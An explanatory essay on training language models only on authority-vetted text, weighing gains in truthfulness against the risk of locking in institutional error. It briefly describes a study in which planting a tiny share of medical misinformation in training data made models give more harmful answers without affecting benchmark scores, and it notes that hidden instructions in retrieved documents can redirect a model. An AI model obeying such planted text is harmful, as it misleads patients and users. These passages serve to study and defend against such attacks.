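# Training AI models only on officially vetted text: gains in truthfulness and the risk of locking in institutional error

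## What it means to train a model only on vetted text

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns from a corpus, a very large body of text that its developers assemble. Most of that text comes from the public web, which includes rumours, advertising and quarrels as well as sound reference works, and a model that imitates the web will also imitate its falsehoods. One proposed remedy is to train models only on a vetted corpus, in which a named authority has approved all the text as reliable. The authority could be a state, a profession, a publisher or the developer itself. An example would be a medical model trained only on the guidelines of a national health ministry.

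Vetting is appealing because a model cannot copy a falsehood that is not in its training text. But the authority will also approve text that contains its own mistakes, and exclude the critics who might have pointed them out.

### How text becomes probability

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women", 5 per cent to "men", and ever smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

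Truth plays no direct part in pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text carries no "true/false" labels, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. What it learns depends largely on how often each claim appears. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred sentences giving the year a certain bridge opened, of which ninety give 1932 and ten give 1933. A model that simply matched its corpus would assign a probability of 90 per cent to 1932 and 10 per cent to 1933, even if 1933 were the right year. Deleting the ten sentences that give 1933 would push the probability of 1932 towards 100 per cent without any new evidence about the bridge.

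Real models follow this rule only roughly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent of the probability shared by the two, depending on model size, which is close to the even split in the corpus. When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59 per cent. These are toy corpora, and with one false rule of a different design the models shifted somewhat towards the correct answer, so the even split is only a tendency.

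How often a fact appears in the training text also affects how reliably a model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied this in *OLMo*, a language model whose developers publish its corpus, and found that the chance of correct recall rose linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. A vetted corpus therefore has to be large as well as accurate, because a model may barely learn a true statement that appears in it only twice.

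The research paper behind OpenAI's article, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, shows that training would lead to errors even if the data contained none. The standard example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so the model produces a plausible date when the corpus has too little information. Vetting can keep out falsehoods that a model would otherwise copy, but it does much less to stop the model from making up its own.

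### Where someone chooses the text

Developers already select their training text heavily. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan built an English corpus from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The team began with 184.9 billion documents and counted how many remained after each step.

| Step | Documents left | Ground for removal |
|---|---|---|
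| Removing exact copies | 41.4 billion | Identical text |
| Blocklist of web addresses | 39.1 billion | Spam and adult sites |
| Fixed rules | 34.2 billion | Form, such as too few words or too many symbols |
| Scores from a small model | 23.2 billion | Poor writing, incoherence, incompleteness, unsafe content |
| Removing near copies | 6.4 billion | Nearly the same wording or content |

They then sampled from the remaining documents and were more likely to pick those that scored well for knowledge, reasoning and usefulness, or that added variety. A vetted corpus would replace the blocklist with a list of allowed sources, so every source would be excluded until the authority approved it.

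Weighting can matter as much as exclusion, because a model's probabilities depend on the share of each kind of text in its training data. In *HukukBERT*, Öztürk, Türkoğlu and Buz-Yalug (2026) describe a corpus of Turkish law that rulings of the Supreme Court of Appeals would have dominated. They cut those rulings from 14.48 to 3.51 gigabytes and increased the bar association's journal tenfold. All of these texts came from respectable sources, but someone still had to decide how much weight to give each one.

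Post-training follows pretraining and uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes one part of it as supplying "examples of appropriate outputs". Whoever writes the examples or rates the answers makes a further selection, which may conflict with the choices made in selecting the corpus.

The last choice is which sources the model can use when it answers. In retrieval, a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) stresses that the sources a model looks up can differ from those it was trained on, and can change overnight. It gives the example of the discussion site Reddit, whose share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from an average of 3.83 per cent to 0.52 per cent in August 2026, with no public explanation. A developer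 could train a model on an open corpus and limit retrieval to a vetted list, or train it on vetted text and leave retrieval open. Approving sources for retrieval also carries a risk. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained not to give in to users can still give in to a misleading source that comes with an endorsement.

### Vetting for truth and filtering for other things

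Almost none of the selection in the table above concerns truth. A quality filter is an automatic rule or classifier that keeps or drops text by its form or style, without judging whether it is true. Li and colleagues report that their scoring model rejected documents mostly for garbled text, broken sentences and noise, rather than for factual errors.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests how much style affects whether a page passes a quality filter. The researchers had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers that developers use to pick "educational" text all scored the rewritten pages higher than the originals, and roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages rose above the usual threshold for admission. The researchers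 concede that the rewriting must have introduced some inaccuracies, so the exact figures are approximate. Still, a filter this sensitive to style is poor protection against well-written falsehoods.

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception. It describes a French and English corpus built with a classifier whose six criteria include "factual reliability and use of credible sources", alongside others such as grammar and clarity. A language model assigned the original low, medium and high labels, and a much smaller model learned to predict them from the opening of each document. Nobody checked the documents' claims against other sources. The result is a model's estimate of reliability, which may well be better than nothing but falls short of an authority's approval of a text.

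Filters for safety and copyright are even further from vetting. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company used the US government's list of notorious piracy markets to decide which sites to leave out. A filter like this can exclude an excellent textbook because it is on a pirate site, while letting through nonsense that was lawfully published.

### Error, lock-in and confidence

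An institutional error is a false or unsupported claim that an authority endorses as established, such as a ministry guideline recommending a useless drug. The error may do limited harm if someone notices it and the authority corrects it. An error is locked in when it persists because it has become harder to notice or correct.

Klonick and DiResta describe something close to lock-in at Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Nobody seems to have planned it, but as of August 2026 the site appeared not to have updated an article since 24 April, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were in its queue. AI systems kept citing its pages, and one estimate put the total at about 356,000 citations.

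Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80 per cent confidence, four in five of them are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, and OpenAI argues that it takes much less computation, because a small model that can't process Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know".

A question is contested when informed people disagree about it after seeing the available evidence, such as whether a particular rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. The word "reliable" gives a vetting body little guidance on such questions. The body can approve text supporting one answer, approve text supporting several, or leave the subject out, and each choice produces a different model.

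### How close practice comes

Leading developers are far from training only on vetted text. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's summary puts the text behind GPT-6 Astra at more than 10 trillion tokens. It lists Common Crawl, government pages, community sites, conversations with users, and text that the company's earlier models wrote. An authority would find the model-written text hard to vet because it has no human author. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same order of magnitude and says that its crawler may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". The company also uses licensed datasets and physical texts. Both companies report filtering, OpenAI for quality, safety and copyright and Anthropic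 to remove illegal content, but neither summary mentions checking whether the text is true.

The public disclosures developers have made so far would not let anyone check a claim that a training corpus was fully vetted. The European Commission promises copyright holders detailed descriptions of the datasets in its *General FAQ*, but *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AIAL research group at Trinity College Dublin, found most of the summaries too general to be useful. No provider named the specific websites it crawls, and most of those that use Common Crawl did not say which version. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's disclosure law were just as broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

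Specialised models come closer to training only on vetted text, though each still has some exposure to unvetted text. The Turkish legal corpus consists almost entirely of court decisions, legislation and legal scholarship, much of it from state databases. But it includes some Wikipedia, and the model trained on it started from the parameters of a general Turkish model. The corpus is also tiny. Its 19 gigabytes amount to less than 5 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, which is about a two-thousandth of the minimum that OpenAI reports.

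Developers of legal models also disagree about what approval should cover. Öztürk and colleagues keep some repealed legislation. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a corpus that favours provisions now in force and documents from the past five years, and that runs web pages through one of the "educational" classifiers that Wikipedia-style rewriting can sway. Age is an awkward test in law. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists, notes that some old precedents still bind while newer ones have lapsed.

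That model, from the information company Thomson Reuters, is an example of a professional publisher building on an existing model. Its developers took Qwen, a Chinese model with openly available parameters, and trained it further on data they had chosen. They say they have "no control" over the data used to train the original. Further training can still change a great deal. On their test of political neutrality, the large Qwen model scored 51.5 per cent and theirs scored 97.3 per cent. The test does not measure how much of the earlier material remains in the parameters and might surface in answers to other questions.

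In medicine, there is a wider gap between choosing text by subject and approving its content. *MedLLM* (2026) cut general web text into passages of about a thousand words, compared each with questions from medical examinations and research datasets, and kept the half that resembled them most. This selects for medical subject matter, so a passage that used the right vocabulary but gave the wrong dose would probably get through. Stricter vetting, however, would remove some useful explanations of clinical jargon. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) traced where openly available corpora explain such jargon and found that peer-reviewed articles supply the largest single share, with the rest spread over many kinds of source. It also warns that models pass on unsupported medical claims, so less strictly vetted text supplies both useful explanations and false information.

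National models also vary in how much they rely on officially vetted text. *Gaperon* received French public funding but was trained mostly on web text, and no official decided which claims were sound. China, by contrast, has officially approved corpora. Training only on vetted text is therefore one end of a scale, and existing models fall at many points along it. A developer can also move towards vetted text at one stage of training while still using unvetted text at another.

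Positions on vetted text differ on how often authorities endorse errors, and for how long. They also differ on whether a model can produce the right answer when its sources are wrong, and on how reliable its confidence is once dissent, the text that contradicts the authority, has been removed. They disagree about how corrections reach a model that has already finished training, and they give very different answers about who should choose the text.

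## The case for vetted training data

A model trained to predict text learns to give the answers that people tend to write, and on some subjects those answers are mostly wrong. Larger models predict their training text better, so they may repeat popular mistakes more faithfully than smaller ones. Supporters of vetting conclude that developers should remove such mistakes from the text before training.

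### Imitative falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two reasons why a model gives a false answer. The first is that it has learned too little. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), and a larger model would probably do better. The second is that the model has learned its training text well, and that text makes a false answer highly likely. They called such an answer an imitative falsehood. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The largest, with 500 times as many parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

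"TruthfulQA" measures how often models repeat human falsehoods. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. The researchers tried an initial batch on the largest GPT-3, removed the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" passed. A separate score recorded whether the answer was informative.

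The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

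To test whether odd wording had confused the larger models, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, and GPT-Neo/J got worse with size even though the researchers had screened the questions only against GPT-3. Imitation of training text is the most likely explanation for most of the false answers, although the researchers conceded that models might also have subtler weaknesses in handling meaning.

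TruthfulQA's standard of truth resembles that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, and each reference answer has a supporting source of that kind. A model trained only on such sources should score well, but it would also get full marks for repeating any error they shared. The test therefore measures how well a model avoids folk beliefs, but it would rarely detect an institutional error. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 per cent of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the checkers' mistakes.

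The 58 per cent figure is for models from 2021. Systems released soon afterwards did better, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could browse the web, but all still scored well below the person. Scores for newer models are hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021, and the models may have been trained on them. On a different measure, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding confident false claims about the world. It attributes progress on such claims to training that drew on data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. So developers can reduce false answers considerably without a vetted corpus. Supporters of vetting could still cite the report's warning that the remaining errors may become more dangerous, because people come to trust a model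 that is usually right.

### The proposal to curate the corpus

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. It suggested curating training text as one way to achieve this.

Evans and colleagues granted that models trained on the web are already somewhat truthful. GPT-3 answered 44 per cent of questions correctly across a wide range of standardised tests, well above chance, and its confidence tended to be higher on subjects where it was more accurate. But they argued, in what they called a speculative argument, that where people usually write something false, a model that is better at predicting text will be better at reproducing the falsehood. A model trained to imitate people also learns to say "I don't know"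 at the wrong times, they added, because what it knows differs from what the people who wrote its training text knew.

They proposed three changes to the text:

- Developers could write new text and filter existing text to make the corpus more accurate and more explanatory. Textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists would count for more, and less reliable material for less.
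- They could include texts that carry judgements of their truthfulness, such as flags from social media users, which is a form of labelling.
- They could add information that helps to settle whether a statement is true, such as maps, pictures, sensor readings or database entries.

Suppose 900 web pages claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, and 100 textbook passages deny it. A model that imitated this corpus would favour the myth by nine to one. If training counted each textbook passage nine times, the two claims would carry equal weight. A vetted corpus would include only the textbook passages. *Truthful AI* mostly recommends the milder method, reweighting, but either method requires somebody to decide which sources to trust, and the paper warns that capture or ossification could corrupt those decisions.

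The main alternative was reinforcement learning, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Evans and colleagues pointed out that its success depends on how well the raters can spot falsehoods. A complex false statement may earn a good rating, and the model then learns to produce more like it. Curating text also depends on human judgement, so they suggested combining the two, training first on a more accurate corpus and then with careful ratings. They also suggested having systems retrieve facts from a textbook or article, which would turn much of the problem into one of building reliable sources.

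Curation cannot remove every falsehood that comes from imitation. Researchers in Oxford asked GPT-3 where the nearest supermarket was, and its answer was the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That might be true for some Americans, but it was false for the researchers. The sentence could have been accurate in the text the model learned it from, so a vetting body would have had no reason to remove it.

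More recent supporters stress deliberate manipulation. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) draw on their work on misinformation and safety policy for technology companies. They argue that posts attacking medical science spread far better on social media than posts defending it, and so take up too large a share of the training data. They also describe "data voids", subjects with so little text that a hostile group can supply most of it, which is a serious problem for any model that learns from how often claims appear.

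Their remedies include giving more weight to authoritative sources on sensitive topics, giving less weight to medical pages that rely heavily on obscure journals, and checking claims with local fact-checking organisations. They would keep some false material. For example, a description of a common financial scam could stay, with suitable context, while most repetitions of it would be removed. They admit that curating large datasets is expensive, but argue that a developer who paid for it would gain an advantage over competitors whose models people no longer trusted.

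### How much harm a little false text can do

Medicine offers striking evidence for vetting. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of data poisoning, the deliberate planting of false text in training data. They added medical misinformation to a popular training dataset and compared models trained with and without it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when false text made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 per cent. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

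The 4.8 per cent increase is modest, but the study is worrying because such a tiny amount of text caused it and the usual tests missed it. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the damaged models matched the undamaged ones on all five medical benchmarks, and neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions repaired them. This is a reason to check text before pretraining rather than try to correct the model later. Artsi and colleagues add that about 27 per cent of the medical concepts in the dataset came from web sources that nobody moderates. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a short summary from the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, concludes that safe models "must be trained on accurate information".

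The study supports vetting against sabotage more strongly than vetting against ordinary mistakes. The planted text concentrated on chosen medical topics, whereas honest errors scatter across many subjects and often contradict one another. Krestnikov found that small models learned a consistent false rule far more readily than random errors, which suggests that this difference matters. By the same reasoning, an authority's mistake could be harmful in a vetted corpus, since every approved document might repeat it in the same form.

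The researchers propose checking a model's answers instead of vetting its training corpus. NYU Langone describes a program that compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, which is a database of medical concepts and the established relations between them. In a simulation, the program caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, so roughly one harmful item in twelve got through. Someone still has to vet the graph, but that is a far smaller job than vetting a whole training corpus.

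The size of that larger job is the main practical difficulty. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an article on health systems, calls expert screening of whole training sets "impractical and prohibitively expensive", and a rough calculation supports this. At three-quarters of a word per token, 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 250,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra. The Turkish legal corpus, at under 5 billion tokens, would take one person at most about 125 years, so a large team could read it in a year or two. Vetting document by document is therefore barely feasible for a specialised model. A general model would need an authority that approved whole publishers, journals or websites, along with any errors in them.

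Even a perfectly vetted corpus would not protect a deployed medical system from hidden instructions in the documents it retrieves. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that such instructions, placed in a web page or clinical note, can change a model's behaviour, and that for systems that retrieve documents this risk is often more pressing than poisoned training data.

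### What textbook-style training gained and lost

Microsoft's phi models test a related idea, that a model learns more from text that teaches well. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a model for writing computer code, on about 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, on the first attempt, although it was much smaller than competing models. Neither the web text nor the generated text needed an authority's approval.

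Text that a model writes can contain that model's mistakes. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Personalized Community Question Answering* (2024) reports a manual check of three models' answers to 100 questions from online communities. GPT-3.5 was wrong 36 per cent of the time, and two later phi models were wrong 35 and 41 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to rank the three, and questions about, for example, the title of an Italian film are harder for a model than beginners' programming exercises. Still, textbook-style training had not made the phi models reliable on facts.

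*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) suggests that training phi-1.5 on textbook-like material reduced toxic output compared with training on web text alone. The model passed 47 of 86 prompts designed to draw out toxic or biased text and failed 34. In one comparison, the web-trained model Falcon-7B responded with science fiction about trying to kill everyone, while phi-1.5 responded with textbook prose.

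*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), which covers a later model, gives the clearest account of the losses. It describes an experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model trained entirely on synthetic text, meaning text written by language models, and another trained on equal shares of synthetic text and web pages that a model had rewritten. The table shows each model's score relative to the older phi-3-medium, which was trained on a mix of web and synthetic text.

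| Test | Synthetic text only | Synthetic text and rewritten web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Examination questions (MMLU) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −14.8 | −7.7 |

The synthetic text improved performance in mathematics and programming but badly hurt factual recall. Abdin and colleagues also found that models trained only on synthetic text gave more made-up answers. Rewritten web pages recovered about half of the loss on trivia, presumably because they contained facts that the synthetic text lacked. A vetted corpus could cause the same problem if it excludes the hobby sites and local histories where obscure facts appear, because the model will then either lack those facts or make something up.

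The researchers responded by putting web text back. In phi-4 itself, ordinary web pages supplied 15 per cent of the training tokens, rewritten web pages another 15 per cent and synthetic text 40 per cent. Code, academic papers and books made up most of the rest. Training went over the synthetic text almost 14 times and the web text only slightly more than once. *Truthful AI* had proposed this kind of reweighting, although here the favoured text was chiefly meant to teach reasoning. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, its larger teacher model, by 80.4 to 74.6 on competition mathematics.

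On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0, against 7.6 for its predecessor and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues argue that the low score is misleading. During post-training they taught the model to decline questions it could not answer, so it guessed less often on SimpleQA and scored lower than it had before. Declining is better behaviour, but it came from post-training and had little to do with the choice of corpus. The finished model still sometimes made up a biography when asked about a plausible but fictitious name.

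Some of the work behind phi-4 involved checking for truth. The team ran synthetic code to see whether it passed tests, and found that small errors in source material could seriously spoil the text a model wrote from it. Where collected questions lacked reliable solutions, the team had a model answer each one several times and used the most common answer. This majority vote is a much weaker check than running code, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will give it most of the time, and the vote will select it.

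### Filtered web text as a rival

If clean and instructive text accounts for most of these gains, a developer might get them from the open web without consulting any authority. The idea goes back to RefinedWeb, a corpus that the Falcon developers built entirely from web pages in 2023. The title of the paper on RefinedWeb ends with its main finding, "Outperforming curated corpora with web data only". According to Li and colleagues, the Falcon developers used the layout code of web pages to extract text precisely, and scored each page on its length, its structure and the authority of its web address, none of which tests the page's claims against evidence.

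RefinedWeb is evidence against the assumption that a good corpus must consist of hand-picked sources. It is weaker evidence against vetting, because the field uses "curated" loosely. Developers chose the older curated collections by type of source, such as Wikipedia and books, without checking each claim.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared several datasets by training the same small model on about 21 billion tokens from each, then averaging each version's scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills.

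| Dataset | Kind of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Filtered web pages | 13.77 |
| Nemotron-HQ-Synth | Synthetic | 13.54 |
| REWIRE | Synthetic | 13.49 |
| FineWeb, high-quality part | Web pages with high educational scores | 11.82 |
| Cosmopedia | Synthetic | 10.33 |
| SYNTH | Synthetic | 10.03 |
| FineWeb, low-quality part | Web pages with low educational scores | 8.83 |

The best filtered web corpus narrowly beat the best synthetic ones and was far ahead of the others. The three-point gap between the two parts of FineWeb shows that filtering still matters a good deal, even when pages are chosen only for how educational they seem. All these scores are low because the models were small and trained briefly, so the scores are useful only for comparing datasets.

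Filters can also be too strict. Li and colleagues found that a common rule against pages with few alphabetic characters, intended to catch garbled text, also removed pages full of mathematical formulas. The traditional rules would have kept only 12.7 billion documents, little more than a third as many as their relaxed rules. They argue that highly selective filters narrow the range of a corpus and remove rarely mentioned knowledge. Models with about 3 billion parameters did 1.8 per cent better on average when trained on their broader corpus than on strong competing ones. The gain is small, and the corpus differed from its competitors in other ways, including how the team removed duplicates. But the result fits with phi's weakness on trivia, and it suggests that a short list of approved sources would leave gaps in a model's knowledge even if every source were accurate.

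### Gains from truth and gains from better teaching

Another experiment by Niklaus and colleagues helps to separate the value of accurate text from that of instructive text. They had a small model rewrite the same collection of web pages in various formats, then trained on an equal mixture of rewritten and original pages. Turning the pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions raised the average score to 15.31. Tables scored 14.83, lists of questions and answers 14.45, and step-by-step tutorials 14.30, all above DCLM. Adopting Wikipedia's authoritative style did not help, scoring only 13.14, and restating the pages' facts in textbook-like passages scored 11.81. The underlying pages were the same each time, so the differences must come mostly from presentation.

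A larger, more knowledgeable rewriting model didn't help much either. Pages rewritten as math problems by a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.31, against 14.76 for a 27-billion-parameter model. If factual accuracy had driven the improvement, the larger model should have done better, since it would probably have introduced fewer mistakes.

Most of the measured gains in mathematics, programming and general examinations therefore come from cleaner or more instructive text, so a developer can achieve them without a vetting body. Checking for correctness probably also helped the phi models, especially where the team could run the code, but Abdin and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of clearer exercises.

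Vetting for truth brings a narrower gain, but in medicine it could matter more than a few points on a benchmark. Keeping false medical text out of the training data prevents the harm that Alber and colleagues caused by adding it. TruthfulQA suggests a similar benefit for popular misconceptions, though it compared models of different sizes, not vetted and unvetted text. Invented answers are a separate problem. They became more common when Microsoft's researchers removed web text altogether, and post-training reduced them more than any choice of corpus did.

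None of these experiments trained matching models on vetted and unvetted text of the same style and size and counted their false answers. The experiments show that false text can do harm, but not how much more truthful a model would become if an authority approved all of its training text.

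## The case against letting one authority decide

The main objection to a single authority starts from its fallibility, since it can't tell in advance which of the claims it approves will prove wrong. When Alber and colleagues added medical falsehoods to a training dataset, they knew which documents were false because they had planted them, but a vetting body has no such list.

### Mill's argument

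The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). "All silencing of discussion", he wrote, "is an assumption of infallibility." If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct their mistake. More often, Mill thought, the accepted opinion and its rival each contain part of the truth, and suppressing the rival removes the part that the accepted opinion lacks. Even when the accepted opinion is wholly true, he argued, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", repeating it without knowing the grounds for it and in time forgetting what it means.

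Mill agreed that authorities must act on their best judgement even though they may be wrong. But he distinguished between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent such attempts. He argued that people could trust Newton's physics because anyone was free to attack it. By this reasoning, a health ministry may fairly have a model recommend the standard treatment, but removing the papers that dispute the treatment would shield it from refutation. A textbook paragraph summarising the critics would not have satisfied Mill either, because he thought people should hear objections from those who believe them.

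Mill was writing about laws and social pressure that stop people from speaking, and leaving a pamphlet out of a training corpus doesn't stop anyone from speaking. His point about lost corrections still applies, because the missing pamphlet may have contained the correction. His point about decaying beliefs concerns human understanding, so it applies only if people come to get their opinions largely from the model. Mill also didn't estimate how often a suppressed opinion turns out to be right. On some medical subjects the excluded text might be almost entirely wrong, and a vetting body could reasonably ask how much harm to patients would be justified by including the small part that is right.

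### Capture and ossification

Evans and colleagues proposed curating training text for accuracy, but they also described how an official body that rules on the truth of AI systems' statements might fail. A body that approved training text would make similar judgements at an earlier stage.

One bad decision by a single authority could outlast the people who made it. On a politically charged subject, an interested group could get sympathetic judges appointed, human or AI, who rule in its favour. Later judges might then follow those rulings as precedent, or the authority might assess new claims with AI systems it has already certified as truthful. The original ruling could then survive for a long time, even if nobody still at the authority would have made it.

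Capture is most likely where a claim is already controversial, because otherwise nobody has a reason to seize control of the authority. Ossification affects claims that look settled now and become doubtful later. Suppose a body approves a nutrition textbook, trains a model on it, and five years later uses that model to screen new papers. The model may well mark down a paper that contradicts the textbook, even if the paper is good. Rules against bribery and partisanship wouldn't prevent this, because it involves no misconduct.

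Evans and colleagues present this as a risk to plan for and cite no case of it happening to an AI system. They also think the damage might be limited, since rules on AI speech leave people free to say what they like. But they worry that the rules could spread to human speech, for instance if people were expected to have an AI assistant vouch for everything they said. They still favour standards of truthfulness, provided the body's rulings rest on evidence rather than precedent.

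### When a whole group drops the better option

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, built a model in which a community does not do best when everyone sees all the evidence, although Mill's argument might suggest that it would. Four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only those who favour the new treatment produce evidence about it. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it get disappointing results.

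| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | Treatment used | Probability after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A disappointing result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds in the new treatment's favour by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. Two disappointing results reduce them to 0.86, or a probability of 0.46.

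All four researchers now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 times 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had seen only her own result, she would still have put the new treatment at about 0.56 and tried it again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In his main simulations the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. The researchers know only that the new treatment's rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round every researcher treats 1,000 patients, then revises their beliefs using their own results and those of certain colleagues. The difference between the treatments is so small that, about 46 per cent of the time, a batch of 1,000 patients on the better one will contain more failures than successes.

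Zollman compared groups of researchers who all saw one another's results with groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. Groups of ten settled on the better treatment in about 89 per cent of runs when they shared everything and in about 97 per cent when arranged in a circle, though the circle took much longer. When researchers share everything, a string of unlucky results reaches all of them at once, and they may all give up on the better treatment. In a circle, those results discourage only a few researchers, and the others keep testing it.

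A single model that everyone consults resembles another of Zollman's networks, a circle in which one member's results reach the whole group. That group did worse than the plain circle but better than the group that shared everything. When he tested every possible network of up to six researchers, the total number of connections predicted failure, but how unequally they were distributed did not. So the danger is that everyone receives the same evidence at the same time, whoever supplies it. An open corpus doesn't prevent this if the whole profession reads it through one model.

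The result also depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried others, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also benefited less from the circle. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the circle in all of them, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for full sharing.

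Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication helps only on hard questions, where the options are nearly equal, the group is small or the data are few. Even then they prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep exploring an unpromising theory, though they accept that a community needs a variety of opinions for a while. Zollman's review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), likewise says that variety matters little for easy problems, and that it slows agreement and can polarise a community. In several laboratory experiments, limiting information sometimes improved human groups' search for good solutions. For vetted text, the case for protecting dissent is therefore strongest where effects are small and evidence is thin. If a drug cures most patients, ordinary experience will probably show that an authority was wrong to reject it.

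The same review describes how agreement can grow out of very little evidence. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth, and you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your own draw, that leaves the evidence for blue no better than even, so you say "red" too, and so does everyone after you. Many people end up agreeing, although most of their announcements add almost no new information. A vetting body that counts how many guidelines support a claim could likewise overestimate the evidence if most of those guidelines copied the first.

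### Selective publication

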